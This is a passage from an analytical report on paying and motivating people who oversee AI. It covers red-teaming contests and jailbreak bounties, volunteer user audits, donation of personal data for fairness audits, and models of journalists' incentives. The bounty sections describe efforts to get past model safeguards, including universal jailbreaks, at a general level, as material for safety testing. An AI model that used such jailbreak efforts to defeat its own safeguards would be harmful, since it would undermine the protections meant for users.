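| DEF CON 2023 | Convention attendees | 2,244 | At most 1,870, with one session each | Graphics cards for winners | 2,702 submissions, with success rates reported by type |
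| DEF CON 2024 | Convention attendees | 495 | No figure given | $7,400 | 200 reports, most of them returned at first review |

The last column covers very different kinds of success. At DEF CON in 2023, getting a model to produce a wrong sum counted, while Anthropic wanted a single method that would defeat a safeguard on every question. Turnout is also hard to compare. Fewer people entered at DEF CON in 2024 than in 2023 despite the cash prizes, but the 2024 task was much harder.

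### What an entry is worth

Suppose a developer offers a single prize of $20,000 and 300 equally skilled people enter. If one of them is sure to win, each has a 1 in 300 chance, worth about $67. If an entry takes ten hours, the expected pay is less than $7 an hour, and 299 people earn nothing. In the participation condition, R is now the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it.

Suppose a bounty contest has a single $20,000 prize and takes ten hours to enter. Someone who could earn $40 an hour elsewhere gives up $400 by entering, so for the money alone, she should enter only if her chance of winning is at least 2%. If everyone is like her, entry should stop at about 50 people, when each person's expected winnings fall to $400. *Crowdsearch* (2023), a theoretical paper on contests, discusses models with this kind of equilibrium, in which the probability of taking part settles where cost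 equals benefit.

Now suppose ten of the 300 are specialists, each with a 5% chance of winning. A specialist can expect $1,000, or $100 an hour. The other 290 share the remaining 50% chance, so each can expect about $34, or less than $3.50 an hour. All these amounts are lower if it's possible that nobody will break the safeguard.

Anthropic's public challenge was close to the first version of this example. Anthropic promised $30,000, which comes to $88 for each of the 339 counted entrants, or about $8 an hour. Extra awards raised the average to about $15 an hour, but entrants could not have relied on them.

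### Who enters anyway

Specialists have better odds, and they seem to respond to money. The best evidence comes from Google's bounty for ordinary security flaws. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened after Google raised its maximum reward from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024 for flaws in the areas with the widest impact.

In the six months after the rewards increased, the number of flaws from reports of exceptional merit rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. The numbers did not change significantly in two Google programs with unchanged rewards. The higher rewards did not attract more newcomers, but a few newcomers were unusually productive. Researchers who had taken part before also found more of the most valuable flaws. The higher rewards therefore affected both who took part and which flaws they looked for.

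Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professionals, who earn much of their income from finding flaws, from incidental researchers, who notice a flaw while using a product and make up most of the participants. An incidental researcher needs a reward large enough to make writing a report worthwhile, and raising it further has little effect. This explanation fits the data, though Wang and colleagues could not observe people's motives. They were all affiliated with Google, and because they studied only one company and one change in rewards, they could not rule out other causes.

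Maillart (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, found that a researcher can expect to discover only a limited number of flaws in any one bounty program, and that new programs draw researchers away from older ones. A busy new AI bounty may therefore increase total testing by less than the amount of testing it receives.

Other entrants want a reputation. Bugcrowd, the platform that handled reports at DEF CON in 2024, gives people with a good record access to further bounties, and McGregor and colleagues say this motivated some entrants. A public test in the autumn of 2024 similarly rewarded skill. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled in the test, which was open to any adult living in the United States. The organizers picked the team for a second, in-person event from the 30 highest scorers.

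Many people also seem to enjoy the work. About 2,500 people lined up before the doors opened at DEF CON in 2023, according to the organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, though most could expect no prize. The following year, the organizers opened by telling the hackers that they would fail to find any flaws. In the participation condition, V includes both enjoyment and reputation. In the invented example, an ordinary entrant with a 1 in 300 chance of a prize would need to value the two together at about $333 to give up $400 of other work.

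### What bounties leave unpaid

Anthropic learned a good deal from its first bounty because it logged failed attempts and asked participants how many hours they had spent. Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak are evidence that a safeguard is hard to beat. In a bounty without such records, people who find nothing have no reason to report, so the developer can't tell a strong safeguard from one that nobody tried hard to break.

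**Harms outside the scope.** OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes ways around its content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as making a model use rude language. It may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Evidence of bias might fail this test because the harm would be a pattern across many answers, with no single fix. OpenAI runs separate private campaigns for some kinds of harm, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, but researchers have to wait for one to open.

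The judges' abilities can also narrow a bounty's scope. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, written by the winner of the 2024 prize for best single report, recounts that the organizers began requiring reports in English on the second day because the judges had difficulty with samples in languages such as Japanese and Korean. Someone who found a flaw that appeared only in Korean would then have had trouble getting paid for it. Later that year, Kennedy and colleagues helped run a Singaporean exercise that tested models for harms of this kind across nine countries and languages.

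A doctoral student who has to publish, or a journalist, may be unable to sign OpenAI's confidentiality agreement. OpenAI has a good reason to keep prompts secret if they might help someone make a weapon, but the agreement also covers findings and communications, many of which are less dangerous. Cohen and Sherrets want disclosure to be the default for AI flaws. They work for HackerOne, which gains if more companies adopt bounties. HackerOne did publicize the results of Anthropic's public challenge, and Anthropic named the winners, so a bounty on a sensitive subject can allow some openness.

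Entrants who test outside the scope may also lose the protection of a safe harbor.

### Paying for effort as well as results

At DEF CON in 2024, the judges added a partial award of $50 for an interesting single example and kept the $500 award for demonstrating a systematic flaw. The security engineer had been frustrated when the judges rejected his single examples. He won some of the small awards, learned what the judges wanted, and then won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without the early payments. But other entrants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks after the first day.

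The winner who wrote for CSET had a similar experience. The winner's first report had eight examples, and a judge replied that it had great potential but needed 20. The winner kept working, and credits both the money and the personal encouragement. These two cases suggest that partial awards and feedback encourage people to continue, but they don't show that partial awards attract more entrants, because both people had already entered.

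Another approach is to offer many prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public contest in 2025 that divided $171,800 among several leaderboards, rewarding the number of successful attacks, speed and being first. This should give people of different skill levels something to aim for, but theorists disagree about whether it attracts more participants. *Crowdsearch* cites one model in which several equal prizes maximize participation and another in which a single prize does.

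Grants most directly address the problem of unrewarded searching. Google (2015) noticed that its products were becoming harder to break and that researchers could get discouraged when they put in time but struggled to find flaws, so it began paying some of them before they submitted one. Under its *Vulnerability Research Grant Rules*, a grant ranges from $500 to $3,133.70, and researchers keep it even if they find nothing. Google asks them to fill out an optional survey about what they examined, because it also benefits from knowing where flaws are hard to find.

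Google's grant rules favor invited experts and people who have already earned rewards from the company. This limits waste but does little for newcomers, and the rules include no figures on whether grants increased participation. Google also lets researchers donate the money to charity and usually doubles the donation. *Cash or Non-Cash?* (2024) offers some support for giving people such choices. In a contest for ideas with over 1,000 participants, cash and donations were the most popular rewards, and letting people choose their reward seemed to improve the quality of their ideas. The experiment did not test whether having a choice made people more willing to enter.

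Sponsors could also pay every participant a fee. In the invented example, dividing the $20,000 equally among 300 people would still give each only $67, though that payment would be guaranteed. To cover each person's $400 in lost earnings, the developer would have to limit entry to 50 people or find another $100,000.

Ghosh and McAfee (2012) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about fees in *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry*. In their model, equally able people decide whether to enter a contest and how hard to work. Moving part of a fixed budget from the winner to all entrants can attract more people and may improve the average entry, but it does not improve the expected quality of the best one. This is a fairly good argument against fees when a developer wants one universal jailbreak. It is less persuasive when the developer wants to check many languages and uses, because weaker entries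 are then valuable too.

Covering expenses has probably brought in some people who would otherwise have stayed away. The nonprofit SeedAI flew 220 students from 18 states to DEF CON in 2023, about a tenth of all participants. Some might have come anyway, but a student who can't afford a flight to Las Vegas is unlikely to come for a small chance of winning a graphics card.

A developer could test whether a flat fee leads more of its accepted applicants to take part. Anthropic, for example, could have offered half of its 405 invitees $200 for completing a set amount of testing, then compared how many in each half became active.

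Unconditional fees have become riskier since AI tools made it easy to write reports. Wang and colleagues say that a flood of worthless AI-written reports in 2025 greatly increased reviewers' workload, sometimes to a critical degree. A developer that paid for every report would attract more of them. In Ghosh and McAfee's model, it is better to charge every entrant a small fee that goes to the winner. The fee would discourage worthless reports, but it would also shut out researchers who already depend on donated credits to test AI models.

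## Volunteer users as auditors

In user auditing, the people who use an AI system, rather than specialists, look for its harmful outputs and report them. Unlike bounty hunters, who set out to find flaws, ordinary users usually come across them while doing something else, such as posting a photograph or booking a hotel. Users who volunteer are usually unpaid. Companies and researchers also recruit users for this work.

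### What users notice and experts miss

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how users discover and investigate harmful behavior in systems they use every day. In one case from 2020, a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and Twitter's software cropped the preview to show only the researcher. Other users ran their own tests. One swapped the colors of two politicians' ties, red and blue, to check whether tie color had determined the crop. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it, but then promised to change how it cropped pictures.

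Experts can miss such problems because they don't know where to look. Shen and colleagues mention a team that spent months removing racial and gender bias from software that writes captions for pictures. The team learned only after launch that the software labeled mosques and synagogues as churches. Such problems may be harder to find in personalized systems. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that arise from how people interact with these systems. A researcher who types test questions into a new account won't see what a chatbot tells someone who has confided in it for months.

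A single volunteer can expose some flaws. When Google Photos labeled a picture of Black people "gorillas", one example was enough to show that something was wrong. But people have to compare many pictures to show that cropping software favors white faces, so it helps if many join in.

These cases show that some people audit AI systems without being asked, but Shen and colleagues chose cases in which this had happened, so they don't show how common it is. The people who started the audits were also not always typical users. A researcher started the Twitter case, a programmer reported the Google Photos label, and the small business owners who investigated Yelp's review filter had money at stake. When another researcher noticed that Twitter's software had cropped out two women's heads, fewer people took up the issue.

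### What 45 students did when they had a choice

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a website they built where users can audit an image generator and discuss their findings. It shows the pictures from two prompts side by side, which helps users spot differences. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those of "Indian people", which were much better in quality.

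The auditors were 45 students from two classes at an American university. After a ten-minute introduction, each spent 40 minutes auditing the image generator Stable Diffusion, then filled out a survey and discussed the experience as a group. They wrote 164 reports, an average of between three and four each. The first report took more than 12 minutes on average, and students tried about five sets of prompts for every report they submitted.

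For the next three weeks, the students could choose to continue on the website's discussion forum. Seventeen of the 45 (38%) did, posting 62 comments on 43 reports. Nine of them wrote at least four comments each, which together made up more than half of the total. Writing a comment is easier than doing an audit, so probably fewer than 38% would have kept auditing for three weeks.

Seven of the nine frequent commenters submitted only one or two reports. One, who wrote eight comments but only one report, said they enjoyed the discussion more and learned more from it. A project that offered only auditing might have lost these people, and practitioners later found the comments useful.

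The students gave several reasons for their interest. Some looked for harms to people like themselves. One said that other students' posts felt more real than the researchers' examples and made them want to add their own. Twelve of the 45 said that seeing what others had covered encouraged them to try neglected topics. Deng and colleagues conclude that a sense of community and identity is a significant motivation for user auditors. This is plausible, but it rests mainly on what students said about a tool they had just used. The study had no comparison group that worked without seeing other people's reports, and it does not explain why 28 students never commented.

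Users who choose what to audit by personal interest also leave some topics underexplored. Of the 205 tags that students used to name an affected group, 69% were for race or gender, even though the website highlighted less explored topics. A practitioner suggested bonus payments for covering those topics, but the study did not test this.

Four months later, the researchers contacted 37 students who had agreed to a follow-up, and 17 replied. About half of those who replied, or eight or nine of the original 45, said they had since looked for bias or harm in AI systems in daily life. Students who were still interested were probably more likely to reply.

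### What companies need before they act

Deng and colleagues also interviewed people who evaluate generative AI at technology companies, seven before they built WeAudit and ten after the student study. Three took part in both rounds. The practitioners wanted a report to state what the user saw, why it was harmful and to whom. They also wanted to know whether the harm affected the user's own community and whether other people agreed. Some asked for a rating of the harm's severity.

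WeAudit's report form includes most of these questions. Users can also tick a box if a harm is relevant to their own identity. One practitioner liked this option because it gave a report more weight without requiring detailed personal data.

To see whether others could follow the reports, the researchers had 84 people from an online recruitment site check them. On average, 80% of the checkers understood why the student considered an output harmful, but dozens of reports were hard to interpret. In a few cases, the research team understood a report that most checkers did not. The researchers suspect that the students who wrote these reports belonged to groups with few members among the checkers. If so, a company that relied on a majority vote could throw out the kind of report it had recruited users to write.

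All ten practitioners said the reports offered useful insights. But they were only imagining how they might use audits done outside their own work, so the study does not show that any company fixed anything as a result.

An earlier study gives reasons to doubt that companies would. For *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Shen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine companies who had involved users in audits. All 12 said they needed clear numbers to persuade managers and other colleagues. When one could offer only "a complex story" instead of the percentage of users who objected, a product manager called this "distracting and counterproductive".

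Eight of the 12 said companies would prioritize some users' complaints over others. One admitted that the business team would put a large group of researchers from a major institute ahead of a single community college user. In the participation condition, p, the chance of making a difference, is therefore lower for people with less influence, who may know about harms that nobody else has noticed.

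Publicity can raise p, as it did in the Twitter case, but it also makes companies reluctant to invite users. Half of the 12 practitioners worried about bad press. One recalled users who looked for the worst output and turned it into a story for social media instead of reporting it to the company. WeAudit's practitioners said comments expressing surprise helped them decide what to fix first, and one explained that such comments predicted what would attract media attention. A company that sets priorities this way may fix embarrassing flaws before more harmful ones.

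### Making the work easier with AI

If auditing took less effort, more people might be willing to do it. Researchers have built AI tools to help, including *Vipera* (2025), which suggests directions for auditing image generators and displays the results visually. The best evidence on how such help affects ordinary users comes from *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), in which 71 students tested an AI shopping assistant for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it. The AI helper suggested test messages, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. About half the students began with the help, so practice should not explain any difference between the two sessions.

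| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Test messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Failures found, as judged by the students | 11 | 51 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The group spent about 77 minutes of work per failure found without help, compared with about 17 with help. Thirty students had a higher success rate with help, six had a lower one, and 35 found no failures with or without it. The number of test messages rose by less than one per student, so the help improved results more than it increased the amount of testing.

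The students themselves decided what counted as a failure, and the AI's warnings and draft reports may have influenced them. The AI flagged a possible failure in 89% of the exchanges it reviewed, and some students complained that it exaggerated. Independent experts who did not know which exchanges involved AI help could have judged the results more reliably.

Twenty-four students said the suggestions led them to consider tests they might not have thought of. One explained that "in a limited time, I cannot think creatively enough". But six said the suggestions narrowed their thinking, and 21 of the 71 never used one. In sessions with AI drafting, students submitted 150 of the 160 reports unchanged. One student said that when working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

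When an AI drafts a user's report, it reduces the work of writing (part of C in the participation condition), but it also lets the user shirk more easily by submitting a respectable report without having formed an opinion. This is a risk for companies that want to know what users think. A company could ask users to write one sentence of their own before it shows them the draft.

All 71 students came from one university course and did the work in class, so the experiment shows how AI help affects people who are already auditing, but not whether it would persuade anyone to start.

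### Disturbing content and the case for pay

Users have to look at harmful outputs to find them. Park and colleagues note that auditors may also have to invent harmful scenarios to test a system, and that both tasks can be a psychological burden. With AI suggestions, auditors could invent fewer scenarios themselves but would still have to read or view the results. Neither student study reports a measure of distress.

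The burden is probably heavier for the people whose help companies need most. A member of a minority may recognize an insult that others miss, but may also be more hurt by it. Deng and colleagues chose students for their first test of WeAudit partly to avoid burdening marginalized communities at that stage.

They argue in the same paper that companies benefit from users' labor and should pay fairly for it, especially when users come from marginalized groups. They also want policies that protect users from harmful material. These are recommendations; the study did not compare different levels of pay or protection.

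Shen and colleagues warn that rewards could weaken people's existing motives or make the work less spontaneous, but they do not test this either. Suppose a user values the work itself at V = 3, its burden on her is C = 2, and all other terms are zero. The sum is +1, so she takes part for free. If a payment of 0.5 makes the work feel like a badly paid job and reduces V to 1, the sum falls to −0.5 and she stops. A payment of 2 would bring it back to +1. So even if the worry is justified, it may be a reason to avoid token payments rather than decent ones.

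The worry also applies mainly to people who would have taken part anyway. All 12 practitioners in the 2022 interviews by Deng and colleagues paid the users they recruited. When a company asks people to spend an hour looking at offensive pictures, there is a strong case for paying them, and the possible loss of spontaneity matters less because the company has already chosen the task. The company could still let other users report problems without pay as they come across them.

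Deciding what to pay for is harder. At a hypothetical rate of $5 per report, the average WeAudit student would have earned about $18 for 40 minutes. A student who tried many prompts but submitted one report would have earned $5, even though practitioners singled out many reports from such students as especially valuable. Hourly pay would be fairer to these students, but one practitioner worried that some people would only pretend to explore. A team at another company considered paying for good feedback in good amounts, but gave up because it could not define good feedback or a good amount.

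Companies can also offer recognition. One practitioner's team gave users stars, ranked them on a leaderboard and let them write recommendation letters for each other. The team found that users enjoyed earning stars, but the 2022 study did not measure whether recognition brought in more people or kept them longer.

### How many would come unasked

To know how many users would volunteer, researchers need to count the people who could have taken part and didn't. Neither student study could do this, because the students had already been given time for the work, an explanation of auditing and a tool. Classroom studies skip nearly all the steps a user at home has to take, which are to notice a harmful output, recognize it as worth reporting, find out where to report it and give up something else to do so. Most people may drop out at one of these steps.

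Even the 17 students who commented voluntarily are a poor guide to the public, because they had just been trained and were discussing reports by fellow students. In public cases such as Twitter's, the volunteers were real users, but nobody knows how many people saw a badly cropped picture and did nothing about it.

Companies are in a better position to find out how many users report harmful outputs and whether payment changes that. Four of the 12 practitioners in the 2022 interviews had built ways for users to report harmful outputs from within a product. Their companies could count how many people use the feature, then check a random sample of outputs (with users' permission) to estimate how many others saw something harmful and didn't report it. They could also offer payment to a randomly chosen half of users and compare how many reports each half sends, how useful the reports are and whether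 people keep reporting after the payments stop.

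## People asked to give personal data for fairness audits

Auditors testing for discrimination ask people for details that many prefer to keep private, such as their ethnicity or sexual orientation. By contrast, people who report a chatbot's insulting answer can say as little about themselves as they like.

### Why the audit needs these details

Suppose a hiring program invites 460 of 1,000 applicants to an interview. An auditor cannot tell from this total whether the program discriminates against ethnic minorities. She needs applicants to disclose their ethnicity so that she can compare invitation rates. If the program invited 60 of the 200 applicants from ethnic minorities (30%) and 400 of the other 800 (50%), the minority rate is 0.6 times the rate for the other applicants.

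Most institutions that run fairness audits have incomplete demographic data, according to Tomar's *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025). Some never collected it, some keep inconsistent records, and some asked people who declined to answer.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits companies by default from processing sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity. In hiring, consent may not lift this ban, because applicants may feel unable to refuse a possible employer. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act makes an exception for detecting bias in high-risk systems, which include hiring software, if the company uses strict safeguards. The company still needs applicants to supply the data.

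### Adding up answers that nobody sees

One such safeguard is secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from data that none of them can read. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each answer 1 if they belong to an ethnic minority and 0 if they don't. Each splits the answer into three numbers that add up to it, and sends one to a university, one to a nonprofit and one to the hiring company.

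| | Answer | University receives | Nonprofit receives | Company receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 5 | −7 | 3 |
| Ben | 0 | −2 | 6 | −4 |
| Chloe | 1 | 4 | 1 | −4 |
| Total | 2 | 7 | 0 | −5 |

Each party announces only the total of its own column. The three totals add up to 2, the correct count, and no party has seen anyone's answer. Real systems use random numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so that a single number reveals nothing about the answer. The parties can then repeat the addition for the invited applicants only, to work out the share of minority applicants whom the company invited. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses this kind of computation to measure wage gaps by gender and race.

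The method fails if all three parties secretly combine their columns. It also cannot hide anything that can be worked out from the result. In a group of three, a total of 3 would reveal every answer, so the groups have to be larger.

*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* describes a version with two parties, the hiring company and a trusted third party. If an applicant's answer is x, one party stores x + r and the other stores x − r, where r is a random number, so the two stored values average to x. The third party splits the answer, so applicants must trust it to delete x and r afterwards. Splitting the answer on the applicant's own device would avoid this problem.

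Another safeguard, differential privacy, adds random noise to the published results. The noise makes it harder to learn about any one person, but it also makes the results unreliable when few people take part. The same paper cites a finding that the results are reliable with about 1,000 people at one privacy setting, and with more than 5,000 at a much stricter one. An audit may therefore be unable to use differential privacy if many people refuse to take part.

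### Choosing between two offers

The paper, published in February 2026, reports an experiment on which safeguards and terms would persuade job seekers to donate their data. The experiment used conjoint choice tasks, which ask people to choose between offers that differ in several features at once. One offer might pay $5 and store the data with a specialist company, while the other pays nothing and stores it with a research center. Researchers infer how much each feature matters from many such choices, instead of asking people directly.

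The experimenters recruited 833 job seekers in European countries through an online panel and analyzed the answers of 795. In each of five tasks, participants could choose one of two offers or neither. The offers varied in seven features, and the experimenters used 300 of the 864 possible combinations. Participants also rated nearly all the offers separately. The table shows these ratings converted to a scale from 0 (least acceptable) to 100 (most acceptable), so a score of 40 is an average rating, not the percentage of people who would donate.

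| Feature | Weight in choices | Options and their average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 23.6% | Nothing 40, $1 gift card 59, $5 gift card 80 |
| Storage | 20.3% | Research centers 77, nonprofits 73, specialist companies 57, government (not rated) |
| Fairness aim | 19.2% | Select the most qualified 79, treat groups similarly 74, treat similar individuals similarly 69 |
| Privacy protection | 15.1% | Anonymized and encrypted 76, also split between parties 86 |
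| Data collected | 10.8% | Demographic data 67, plus hiring decisions 70, plus qualifications 75 |
| Who monitors | 6.0% | Auditing agencies and regulators 74, developers of hiring systems 64 |
| Use of the data | 5.0% | Test the system 72, develop and test it 79 |

The statistical model assigns points to every option and adds up the points in an offer to get its value, V. The probability that someone chooses offer A over offer B and "none of these" is

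P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B) + e^V(none)).

If A is worth 1 point and the other two are worth 0, people choose A about 58% of the time. A feature's weight is the gap in points between its best and worst options, divided by the sum of the gaps for all seven features.

The weights therefore depend on which options the experimenters chose to offer. Suppose payment has a gap of 3 points and the other features' gaps add up to 9, so payment has a weight of 25%. If lowering the top payment reduced the payment gap to 1.5, its weight would fall to 14%, even though people would value money the same as before. A feature with more options is also more likely to show a large gap by chance, and storage had four options while privacy protection had two.

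When participants ranked the features directly, they put privacy protection first and payment last. The experimenters suggest that people decide more intuitively when they choose between offers than when they rank abstract features. It may simply be that privacy protection sounds vital in a list, but participants had less to worry about when choosing because every offer already included encryption.

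Participants gave higher ratings to offers that collected more data or allowed more uses of it, which is surprising if they care about privacy. The experimenters think participants felt that their data would then contribute more to fairness. Applicants might also want an audit to consider their qualifications, which would fit the high rating for selecting the most qualified.

Participants may have been unusually willing to donate their data. Before starting, they had to read about the benefits of doing so and correctly answer that donations can support fairness monitoring. Applicants asked by a real employer may not have read or accepted any of this.

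### Whether payment makes up for weaker privacy

Raising the payment from nothing to $5 mattered more on average than splitting the data between parties. For many participants, $5 would probably make up for losing that extra protection. But the data was still anonymized and encrypted without the split, and people rated that option 76. The experiment therefore cannot show whether $5 would persuade someone to share their ethnicity in readable form with their name attached.

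In the participation condition, payment raises R, while splitting the data lowers q, the chance that someone uses the data against the donor. Storing the data with a more trusted organization should also lower the donor's estimate of q. Research centers scored 20 points higher than specialist companies, about the same as the difference between paying $5 and paying $1. An audit with little money could therefore gain a good deal by storing the data with an organization that donors trust.

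Payment also changes who takes part. Participants aged 45 or over rated unpaid donation at 46 and a $5 gift card at 74, while younger participants gave ratings of 39 and 81. Men rated the $5 card somewhat higher than other participants did. The experimenters recommend moderate payments, because high payments could pressure people who need the money and make the sample less representative. They also cite research in which high payments made people suspicious about the value of their data.

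### Promises about health data

Earlier evidence from medicine suggests that privacy promises may have less effect than the hiring experiment implies. *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data* (Wang, De Viti and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 494 Americans who imagined donating their medical records to help develop a treatment. Some read one of four promises: to anonymize the records, restrict access to relevant scientists, delete the records later or use them only for the treatment. Some also read that outside experts, or anyone who wished, could check that the technology worked.

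None of the four promises had a clear direct effect on people's willingness to donate their data. Without any promise, 89% were willing to donate to a nonprofit, but this comparison group had only about 20 people. The odds that people would donate were 62% lower for a for-profit company than for a nonprofit. One respondent refused to donate to a company but was willing to sell it the data "for a reasonable amount."

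The survey is weak evidence that promises of protection don't make people more likely to donate data, because the groups were small. For anonymization by a company, the results are compatible with anything from a 75% fall in the odds of donating to a 70% rise. Each person also saw only one scenario, whereas the job seekers compared two offers side by side, which makes a difference in protection easier to notice.

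People who expected a collector to use their data only for its stated purpose were much more willing to donate, whether or not they had read a promise to that effect. Most promises made people expect this more of for-profit companies, so promises may indirectly increase willingness to donate. Wang, De Viti and colleagues warn that companies could exploit this by exaggerating their protections. Telling people about an audit of the technology made little difference, perhaps because an audit cannot undo a leak. Trust in nonprofits can also be misplaced. The researchers mention a nonprofit mental health helpline that shared its data with a company.

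### What people do when the offer is real

In both studies people only imagined donating. Berke, Mahari and colleagues (2024) tested real decisions in *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users*. They had 6,325 people download their Amazon purchase histories and then asked them to share the files, with names, addresses and payment details removed. Everyone earned $1.50 for the survey whether or not they shared their data, and 79.4% shared it.

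The experimenters randomly offered some people a bonus of 5, 20 or 50 cents for sharing their data, and showed half of the participants which data they would give away. Among people who had no bonus and did not see their data, 76.5% shared. A 50-cent bonus raised this to 83.0%. Offering 20 cents and showing people their data had about the same effect (83.4%), and offering 50 cents and showing the data raised sharing to 88.8%. The 5-cent bonus did not increase sharing.

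People who declined were then asked whether they would have shared for more money. Berke and colleagues estimate that an extra dollar would raise real sharing by 22 to 24 percentage points but hypothetical sharing by only 3 or 4. Some of that difference probably comes from the study design, since people who have just refused may want to be consistent. The real bonuses also went no higher than 50 cents. Still, the result suggests that the hiring experiment may understate the effect of payment.

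The 79.4% is a share of people who had already signed up for a study of their purchases and downloaded their purchase data, so it doesn't measure overall willingness. Participation can be far lower for other kinds of data. The paper on hiring audits cites research in which 24% shared their Twitter data and 6.1% shared data from health apps.

For hiring audits, the closest real case is a campaign by the European research project FINDHR, which also funded the choice experiment. AlgorithmWatch, which worked on the campaign, asked the public for anonymized CVs and made the questions about sensitive data optional. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Project “FINDHR”*, 1,100 people donated. Some people will therefore give such data for the sake of fairness, but this number doesn't show what proportion of those who saw the appeal did so.

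*Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (2025) describes how researchers then used the donated CVs as models for 1,730 artificial ones. Artificial CVs let other people test hiring software without asking for more donations. But they can carry over the biases of the originals and cannot show how a particular employer treated its actual applicants.

### When those who refuse differ from those who agree

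Refusals do not always bias an audit. In the example with 1,000 applicants, suppose half of every group donates data, regardless of who got an interview. The auditor would still find interview rates of 30% and 50%. If only 20 of the 200 minority applicants donated, the estimate would be right on average but unreliable, since one more interview among those 20 would move the rate by five points.

Refusals to donate data bias an audit when they depend on the applicant's result. Suppose a program invites 60 of 200 minority applicants (30%) and 50% of other applicants. If 60% of the invited minority applicants donate their data but only 30% of the rejected ones do, because they have less reason to trust the company, the auditor sees 36 invited and 42 rejected, an invitation rate of 46%. If half of the other applicants donate whatever their result, their measured rate is still 50%. The ratio of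 the minority rate to the other rate rises from 0.6 to 0.92, so a program that strongly disadvantages minority applicants looks almost fair.

The bias could also go the other way, because rejected applicants who suspect discrimination may be especially keen to donate their data, which would make a fair program look unfair. In the hiring experiment, people who felt they had experienced discrimination in job applications gave less weight to privacy protection in their choices.

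The evidence on which groups refuse is mixed. Non-white participants in that experiment rated the weaker privacy protection at 80, while white participants rated it at 74. But *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) cites a study in which 28% of patients were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race, and African-American patients were less comfortable than white patients. Telling a clerk is very different from rating an anonymous, encrypted donation on a screen. Among the Amazon customers, the odds of sharing were 43% lower for Asian participants than for white participants, and 44% higher for women than for men.

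Tomar offers some reassurance about missing data in general. Using American census survey data, Tomar hid some people's race and sex from methods for making a model fairer, then checked whether the audit recommended a different method. The recommendation changed in 37% of comparisons. It changed in 54% when Tomar reran the audit with complete data and a new random sample, so the missing details mattered less than random variation between samples. However, Tomar still used the complete data to measure the gaps between groups, so the test does not cover the error in the example, where the measured gap itself is wrong.

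The timing of the request may matter more than the choice of method. In the two-party scheme, applicants donate their data after the hiring process ends, when they know whether they got the job. Asking when they apply would keep the hiring result from influencing whether they donate, but they might then fear that their answer or refusal could count against them.

If the auditor asks for data afterwards, she can partly check for bias because the company knows whom it invited. In the example, 51% of invited applicants donated their data, compared with 45% of rejected applicants. This suggests possible bias, but it doesn't show that rejected minority applicants account for the whole difference.

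## Models of journalists and stakeholders who bear the cost of oversight

Data donors give up some privacy and may get a few dollars in return. A journalist who investigates an AI company spends weeks on the work, and her reward depends largely on whether readers trust her. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) gives the example of a 2024 Vox report that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from disparaging the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after the story.

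Few studies have measured how such reporting affects developers, so researchers have built mathematical models. In some, journalists or their readers pay for information about AI companies. In another, people affected by an AI agent put up their own resources to let it run or to stop it. The modelers chose the payoffs, and no human subjects took part. The models can therefore show when people would gain more from oversight than they put into it, but not how often that happens.

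### When investigating pays

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with four kinds of players. One kind is commentators, the journalists and other opinion leaders who recommend whether to use a product.

| Player | Choice | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commentator | Investigate, or recommend without investigating | Reputation from a correct recommendation | The investigation, and reputation lost through a wrong recommendation |
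| User | Follow the recommendation, or never use AI | Benefit from a safe product | Less benefit, or harm, from an unsafe one |
| Developer | Make a safe or an unsafe product | Sales | Safety work, or a fine if a regulator catches an unsafe product |
| Regulator | Regulate effectively or not | Income that rises with AI use, and a reward for catching unsafe developers | Effective regulation, and imposing fines |

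A commentator who investigates, at cost c, is always right. One who doesn't is wrong with probability m. A correct recommendation earns her b in reputation and a wrong one loses her w, but only if users are listening. If a share y of users follow recommendations, she earns yb − c by investigating and y[(1 − m)b − mw] by guessing. Investigating pays when

ym(b + w) > c.

Balabanova and her co-authors use m = 0.5 and w = 1 in several simulations, with an investigation that costs either 0.5 or 5. With b = 5, one of the values they try, the payoffs are:

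| Situation | Investigates | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap investigation, all users follow | 4.5 | 2 |
| Cheap investigation, 10% follow | 0 | 0.2 |
| Costly investigation, all users follow | 0 | 2 |

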